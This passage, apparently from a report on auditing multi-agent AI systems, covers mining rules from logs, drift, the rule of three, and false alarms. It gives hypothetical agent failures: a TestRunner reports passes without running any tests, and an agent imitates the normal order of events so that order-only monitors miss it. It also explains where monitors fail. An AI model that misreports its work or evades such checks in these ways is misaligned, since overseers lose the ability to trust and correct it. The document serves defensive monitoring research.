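3. List the rules that appear in one window but not in the next.
4. Pool the runs of the two windows, divide them at random into two new sets, and mine those. Repeat this many times to see how much the rule sets differ by chance.

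The last step is necessary because a miner can report a rule in one window and not in the next even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose 1% of runs break a certain rule, and each window has 100 runs. An exact miner reports the rule only if no run in the window breaks it, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that it reports the rule in only one of two successive windows is 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or about 47%.

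Comparing the number of breaches with the expected number avoids some of this noise. The correction for testing many rules at once is needed here too, because testing 200 rules at the 5% level could produce about ten false alarms a week.

### Ten breaches after an update

Suppose "pass always precedes merge" held for all 1,000 recorded merges. The developer then updates the system, and 10 of the next 50 merges have no earlier pass. The true breach rate before the update could have been as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Even at that rate, the auditor would expect only 0.15 breaches in 50 merges.

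A more direct calculation asks how likely it is that all ten breaches would fall after the update if the update made no difference. Any 10 of the 1,050 merges would then be equally likely to be the exceptions, so the probability is

C(50,10) / C(1050,10) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That is about one chance in 42 trillion.

The calculation assumes the breaches are independent. If all ten happened on one afternoon when the test server was down, they are closer to a single event. The chance that one event falls among the last 50 of 1,050 merges is 50/1,050, or nearly 5%, so the breaches would be only weak evidence against the update. The auditor should check the times and circumstances of the breaches before relying on the tiny probability.

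If the breaches are spread over many days, something has almost certainly changed, but the test can't show whether the change was a fault. The new Committer may have stopped waiting for results. The developer may have decided that documentation patches need no tests, and ten of the 50 patches may have been documentation. Or the new test program may use a label that the auditor's software doesn't recognise. The counts would be the same in all three cases, so the auditor has to read the ten runs and ask the developer what the update was meant to do.

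### The dilemma of re-mining

If the developer did exempt documentation patches, the old rule will keep raising alarms about correct merges, and people will learn to ignore them. The problem can be worse with a probabilistic model. TriCEGAR's prototype learns such a model from an agent's log and assigns zero probability to any transition missing from the log, so a run with a legitimate new step would also have zero probability until the model is next updated.

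Mining again from recent runs removes outdated rules, but it can also remove a rule that the agents have gradually stopped following. Suppose the Committer initially waits for Security before 99% of merges, and this rate falls by half a percentage point each week. With 400 merges a week, a drop that small is well within normal variation, so comparing each week with the previous one will rarely raise an alarm. After 19 weeks, the rate is 89.5%. A miner with a threshold of 0.90 then stops reporting the rule, and later breaches raise no alarm. Comparing each week with the first would typically show a statistically significant decline after about four weeks.

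One CloudLab server was stuck restarting for months without the operators noticing and produced many thousands of unnecessary messages. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that a few servers like this caused the absurd invariants they mined, with ratios as high as 311,785 to 1. They could filter these out because no sensible ratio was above 7 to 1 and the absurd ones started at 15 to 1. A false ordering rule can't be filtered out this way because it has no ratio.

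New behaviour changes the model more slowly if all the old runs are kept. Koohestani and colleagues add new traces to a log, delete nothing, and periodically rebuild their model to include the additions. If the log has 10,000 old runs and 500 new ones, the new behaviour makes up less than 5% of it. The model then takes longer to treat a slow decline as normal, but it also takes longer to accept a legitimate redesign. They tested the prototype on generated file operations with artificial anomalies, which doesn't show how well rebuilding follows a real change.

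### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to label each run with the model's identifier, the prompts, the list of tools and the workflow version, then mine each version separately. This avoids deriving rules from a mix of designs, but it leaves fewer runs for each version. A team that changes a prompt every week may never collect the hundreds of runs needed for reliable rules about any one version. The labels also don't show changes that nobody records, such as a provider updating a model under the same name, and they don't show when the mix of tasks changes.

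An auditor can detect slow decline by keeping the first approved log and comparing every new window with it, as in the four-week example. The auditor can also rerun a fixed set of tasks after each update, so that a change in the mix of tasks cannot explain any difference in the results. Each version needs 299 runs without a breach to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs break a rule. The tasks grow out of date, however, and agents with memory may come to recognise them.

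The third remedy is to let the miner flag a rule for removal but require a person to approve the removal and record the reason. This would have caught the Committer's decline no later than when the rule fell below the threshold. Approval takes time, especially if rules come and go by chance, so the auditor should send only statistically supported changes for approval.

Human approval isn't a perfect standard either. Ahmed and colleagues asked five CloudLab administrators to label 20 daily server records each as normal or anomalous. The mined invariants matched their labels for 70% of the records they considered normal and 73% of those they considered anomalous. But the administrators also distinguished system faults from unusual user behaviour, which the invariants could not do. Anyone who approves removing a rule has to make the same kind of distinction, and needs to see the runs that broke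 the rule.

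## Why rare failures escape

Mined rules can catch a rare failure the first time it happens. Suppose the Committer has merged 1,000 patches, each after a passed test, and then merges one without waiting for the test result. This breaks the rule "pass always precedes merge" and alerts the auditor. Mining the rule required many examples of correct merges but none of the failure, whereas a predictor trained on failed runs needs examples of failures first.

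An audit based on mined invariants catches a rare failure only if the miner kept the rule that the failure breaks, the log contains enough tests of that rule, the failure changes the order of events, and somebody reads the alarm. The failure rates for the code-review team in this section are invented, and the measurements come from conventional software or from mostly single-agent systems.

### Failures already in the log

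Suppose the Committer merges without a passed test in 1 run of 10,000. The chance that a log of 1,000 independent runs contains at least one such merge is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095.

If the log contains even one merge without a pass, an exact miner drops the rule that every merge needs a pass, and later violations raise no alarm. Longer logs are more likely to contain such a failure. If it happens once in 10,000 runs on average, a log of 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of including it. The extra runs that help the auditor eliminate false rules therefore also eliminate rules that describe real safeguards. If the team had 50 safeguards that each failed this rarely, a miner using a log of 1,000 runs would drop the rules for nearly five of them on average.

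Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in conventional software. Programmers often forget to release a resource on rarely executed paths, so even test cases that seem to show correct behaviour can contain the error.

A satisfaction threshold lets the miner keep a well-supported rule despite rare exceptions. If 999 of 1,000 merges had an earlier pass, the miner keeps the rule at a threshold of 0.99, and later exceptions still raise an alarm. But even at a threshold of 0.90, a single exception removes any rule tested fewer than ten times in the log.

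### Situations that hardly ever arise

Suppose only two patches in a log of 1,000 runs changed the login code, and the Orchestrator asked a person to approve each patch before its merge. The rule that approval comes first has no exceptions in the log, but only those two patches could have broken it.

The auditor can calculate how often such a rule might really fail. If the true violation rate is v, the chance of seeing no violation on m independent occasions is (1 − v)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of v at which this chance falls to 5%:

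v = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

For large m, this is close to 3/m, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Occasions without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An Orchestrator that skips the approval most of the time could therefore still produce two approvals out of two. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this kind of inference in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the shortcut to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without seeing a certain complication.

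The bound on the failure rate depends on how many times the failure could have occurred, not on the number of runs. If login patches turn up in 2 of every 1,000 runs, the auditor needs about 150,000 runs to collect the 299 approvals that would bring the bound below 1%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes more pessimistic when people combine its results. Suppose ten rules each held on 1,000 independent occasions. Each rule's violation rate then has a bound of 0.3%, and adding the ten bounds gives 3% for the total. Applying the same calculation to all 10,000 occasions at once gives a bound of 0.03% on the average rate, and therefore only 0.3% on the total.

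### Failures that cleaning removes

Programs that build models from logs often discard rare behaviour as noise. To get rid of "one-off digressions", *Automata from Agent Traces* removes each transition that occurred exactly once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state. Suppose one run of the code-review team went "assign, clear, fail, merge". If that was the only time a merge directly followed a failed test, and rejections followed the other failures, the program deletes the transition from "fail" to "merge".

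If this failure happens in 1 run of 10,000, a log of 1,000 runs has a 9.0% chance of containing it exactly once and a 0.5% chance of containing it more than once. The filter therefore deletes the failure from about 95% of the logs that contain it. Replay fitness barely changes, because the affected run scores 0.75 but the average over all 1,000 runs is still 0.99975.

The filtered automaton would flag the Committer if it merged a failing patch in a new run. But an auditor who studies the automaton would not learn that the Committer has already merged one. If the log had contained two such merges, the program would have kept the arrow for that step and accepted the step as normal from then on.

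A satisfaction threshold removes rules that fail too often but keeps every event in the log. If the log contains 100 failed tests and a merge followed one of them, "fail is never followed by merge" has a satisfaction rate of 99%. The miner keeps the rule, and the auditor can find and read the run that broke it.

An auditor who wants a cleaned model can first save a list of everything that occurred only once. The list may be long, and most items on it may be harmless. In the SWE-agent data, some rare commands, such as "cd", first appeared after more than a thousand runs.

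### The right order with the wrong content

Ordering rules use only the labels of events and their causal order, so they miss any failure that leaves both unchanged. They also miss some that change the order in ways that rules about pairs of events don't cover. Every failure in this table satisfies the rule "pass always precedes merge":

| What differs | Example | A check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
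| Content | The TestRunner reports a pass after running none of the 212 tests. | The number of tests run must be 212. |
| Version | The pass belongs to an earlier version of the patch. | Both events must name the same version. |
| Count | The Committer merges the same patch twice after one pass. | Each merge needs its own pass. |
| Timing | The pass is nine days old, and the rest of the code has changed since. | The pass must be less than a day old. |
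| Three events | The tests pass, then fail, and the Committer merges after receiving both results. | After a failure, a merge needs a new pass. |

Software can mine some of these checks too. Daikon finds rules about the values of variables, and TraceAegis finds rules about the values that agents pass to their tools. But the log has to contain those values. If it records only "TestRunner passes", neither method can discover that no tests ran.

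Learned state machines have a similar weakness because they usually check only neighbouring steps. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, most held-out runs had a full sequence of labels that never occurred in the training runs, but they still fit the automaton because every pair of neighbouring labels had occurred there. A harmful run made of such pairs would fit too. An agent that can imitate the normal order of events passes any check that looks only at order.

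### Real alarms among false ones

Even a failure that raises an alarm can escape if nobody has time to read it. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 contains a serious failure, and the auditor's rules flag 90% of these runs but also 1% of the others. A million runs would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the failure | 90 | 10 |
| Runs without it | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (about 0.9%) are real. A team that completes 1,000 runs a day would get ten alarms a day and one real alarm every eleven days. At 27 minutes per run, reading the ten flagged runs would take four and a half hours a day, and whoever reads them would soon expect every alarm to be false.

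Even good rules can together produce a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the auditor checks 200 rules, and each has a harmless exception in 1 run of 20,000, about 1% of runs will break at least one rule.

Tests on artificial data can hide this problem. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 63,484 agent runs to train and test a detector, and exactly half contained an anomaly. On a set with that balance, a detector with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would be right 98.9% of the time when it raised an alarm.

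Most warnings can be false even when failures are fairly common. The monitor for repetitive behaviour in *Automata from Agent Traces* caught every failure in SWE-smith's synthetic coding runs, but only 16% of its warnings were correct, no better than flagging every run. On the tau2-bench retail tasks, 31% were correct, slightly worse than flagging every run.

A second check can reduce the number of runs the auditor has to read. If the auditor reads only runs flagged by both of two independent checks, each with the same error rates as before, detection falls from 90% to 81%, but about 45% of the alarms are real. However, checks are rarely independent. For example, one mislabelled test report can break several rules at once, so requiring two of those rules to break would not filter out the false alarm.

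### Injecting faults and varying the timing

An auditor who can run the system doesn't have to wait for rare situations. They can use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault or an unusual condition to see what happens. For example, the auditor could submit 300 login patches to a test copy of the code-review team. If the Orchestrator asks for approval every time, the upper bound on the violation rate falls from 78% to 1%, at least for behaviour in tests. Fault injection only covers the rare situations that the auditor thinks of.

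Editing recorded runs serves a different purpose, which is to measure how well the rules detect known faults. *TrajAD* shows how to do this on a large scale:

1. Start with a run that a language model has judged to be sound.
2. Change one step, usually in the middle. The change may be a flaw in the agent's reasoning, a wrong tool call, a pointless loop, or a signal that the task is finished, which the agent then ignores.
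3. Have a language model write the rest of the run so that it is consistent with the error.

The researchers inserted the errors themselves, producing 31,742 faulty runs in which they know where each error is. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 runs and agreed with the labeled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and with the labeled error location in 94.5%.

For the code-review team, the auditor could delete the passed test from 100 recorded runs and, in another 100, keep the steps in order but make the passed test refer to an older version of the code. If the rules flag nearly all of the first group and none of the second, they need a check on versions. These results don't show how often either fault happens in use, or how the agents would have responded to the changed steps.

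Some rare situations depend only on timing. Bollig and colleagues give an example with a Planner, a Reviewer, an Executor and an Orchestrator. The Planner sends out a plan, and the Orchestrator needs both the Reviewer's critique and the Executor's result before it finishes. Review and execution can run in parallel, and a person does the review. If each agent takes the first message that arrives, the Executor can finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. The Orchestrator then processes the result first, and the workflow can't finish correctly.

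If the reviewer always answers within seconds during testing, a failure caused by a slow answer may never appear in the log. Delaying the answer by an hour would reveal it in a single run. Delays don't help detect wrong content, such as a report about the wrong version, because that error doesn't depend on timing.

### Rules from past failures

A past failure can show which rule the auditor needs, even if the log contains only one example. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) used this approach on conventional software in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*. They studied 109 failures in nine widely used distributed systems. In each, the system failed to behave as promised but did not crash or show any other obvious sign of trouble.

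Most of these failures violated guarantees that had been in place since the systems' first stable release. This suggests that old guarantees remain at risk as developers change the code, so a rule based on an old failure can be useful for a long time. Lou and colleagues built Oathkeeper, a tool that infers rules from past failures and checks them while the system runs. In their evaluation, the rules detected newer violations, and they report that the checks added only 1.27% overhead.

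An auditor could adapt the idea to the code-review team. Suppose the Committer once merged a patch based on an old test result, and the developer then repaired the workflow. The auditor runs the same task on the old and new workflows and looks for rules that hold only in the new one, such as "the merged patch is the same version that passed the tests". The failure helps the auditor find this rule, whereas an ordinary miner would count it as evidence against the rule.

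This helps with failures that are already in the log or that cleaning would remove, provided somebody has recognised them as failures. It also helps with wrong content if the rules can refer to values. It can't detect a failure unlike any earlier one. Perracotta's Windows rules and Oathkeeper's rules also concern programs whose code stays the same between releases. It is still unknown whether rules from one agent failure would detect later ones.

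Existing tests are another source of rules, because they record what developers expect. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes T2C, a tool that turns tests into checks for use in production. T2C derived tens to hundreds of checks from the tests of four large distributed systems and detected 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers reproduced. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate for similar failures could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%.

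### Hand-written rules for severe outcomes

A handwritten rule needs no support in the log. If an unapproved change to the login code could let attackers in, the developer can require approval before any change to that code is merged, even if the log contains only two examples or none. Such rules cover the outcomes on the developer's list even when the situations that lead to them are rare, and neither an exception in the log nor a cleaning step can remove them.

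Bollig's merge condition also catches a pass for the wrong version. The condition counts as false if no information from Security has reached the Committer, so the Committer doesn't merge in a run where nobody started the security scan, even if this has never happened before. The condition can't detect a failure report that has been sent but hasn't yet arrived.

A short list of rules also produces fewer false alarms. Suppose five hand-written rules catch the same 90 failures per million runs as the 200 mined rules, and each again has a harmless exception in 1 run of 20,000. The auditor would get about 250 false alarms instead of 9,999, and more than a quarter of all alarms would be real. Alarms from the mined rules can then go into a second queue that the auditor reads when there is time.

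The weakness of checking outcomes is that somebody has to think of them first, but outcomes are easier to list than the ways to reach them. "No unapproved change to the login code goes live" is a sensible rule even if the developer can't imagine how the agents would break it. To enforce it, the developer would have to put the check where every change must pass, such as the code base itself, so that it also catches a merge made through an unrecorded shell command.

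### Estimating the failures nobody has found

An auditor may still want to know how much is left to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as a search for species, where each kind of program behaviour is a species. The pattern of common and rare species helps to estimate how many remain undiscovered and how much longer it would take to find more. The method also addresses the risk that a program has a vulnerability when testing has found none.

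The Good–Turing method described earlier helps estimate this remaining risk. If no run has failed so far and any failure would look like a new kind of run, the chance that the next run fails is at most the chance that it is of a new kind. Good–Turing estimates that second chance, provided the runs are independent and the system stays the same.

For agents, the resulting limit can be too high to be useful. *Automata from Agent Traces* counts how many runs followed a path that no other run in the dataset took. If each path is a separate kind, these shares are the Good–Turing estimates:

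| Dataset | Runs | Estimated chance that the next run takes a new path |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 8,337 | 3.8% |
| Who&When (teams of agents) | 184 | 60.3% |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 82.0% |

A limit of 82% gives an auditor almost no reassurance. Most new paths are probably harmless variations, but the estimate doesn't distinguish them from failures.

Broader categories would lower the estimate. For example, the auditor could count two runs as the same kind if they contain the same pairs of neighbouring labels. But a merge based on an old test result has the same labels as a correct merge, so it would no longer count as new, and the estimate would give no upper bound on how often such merges happen.
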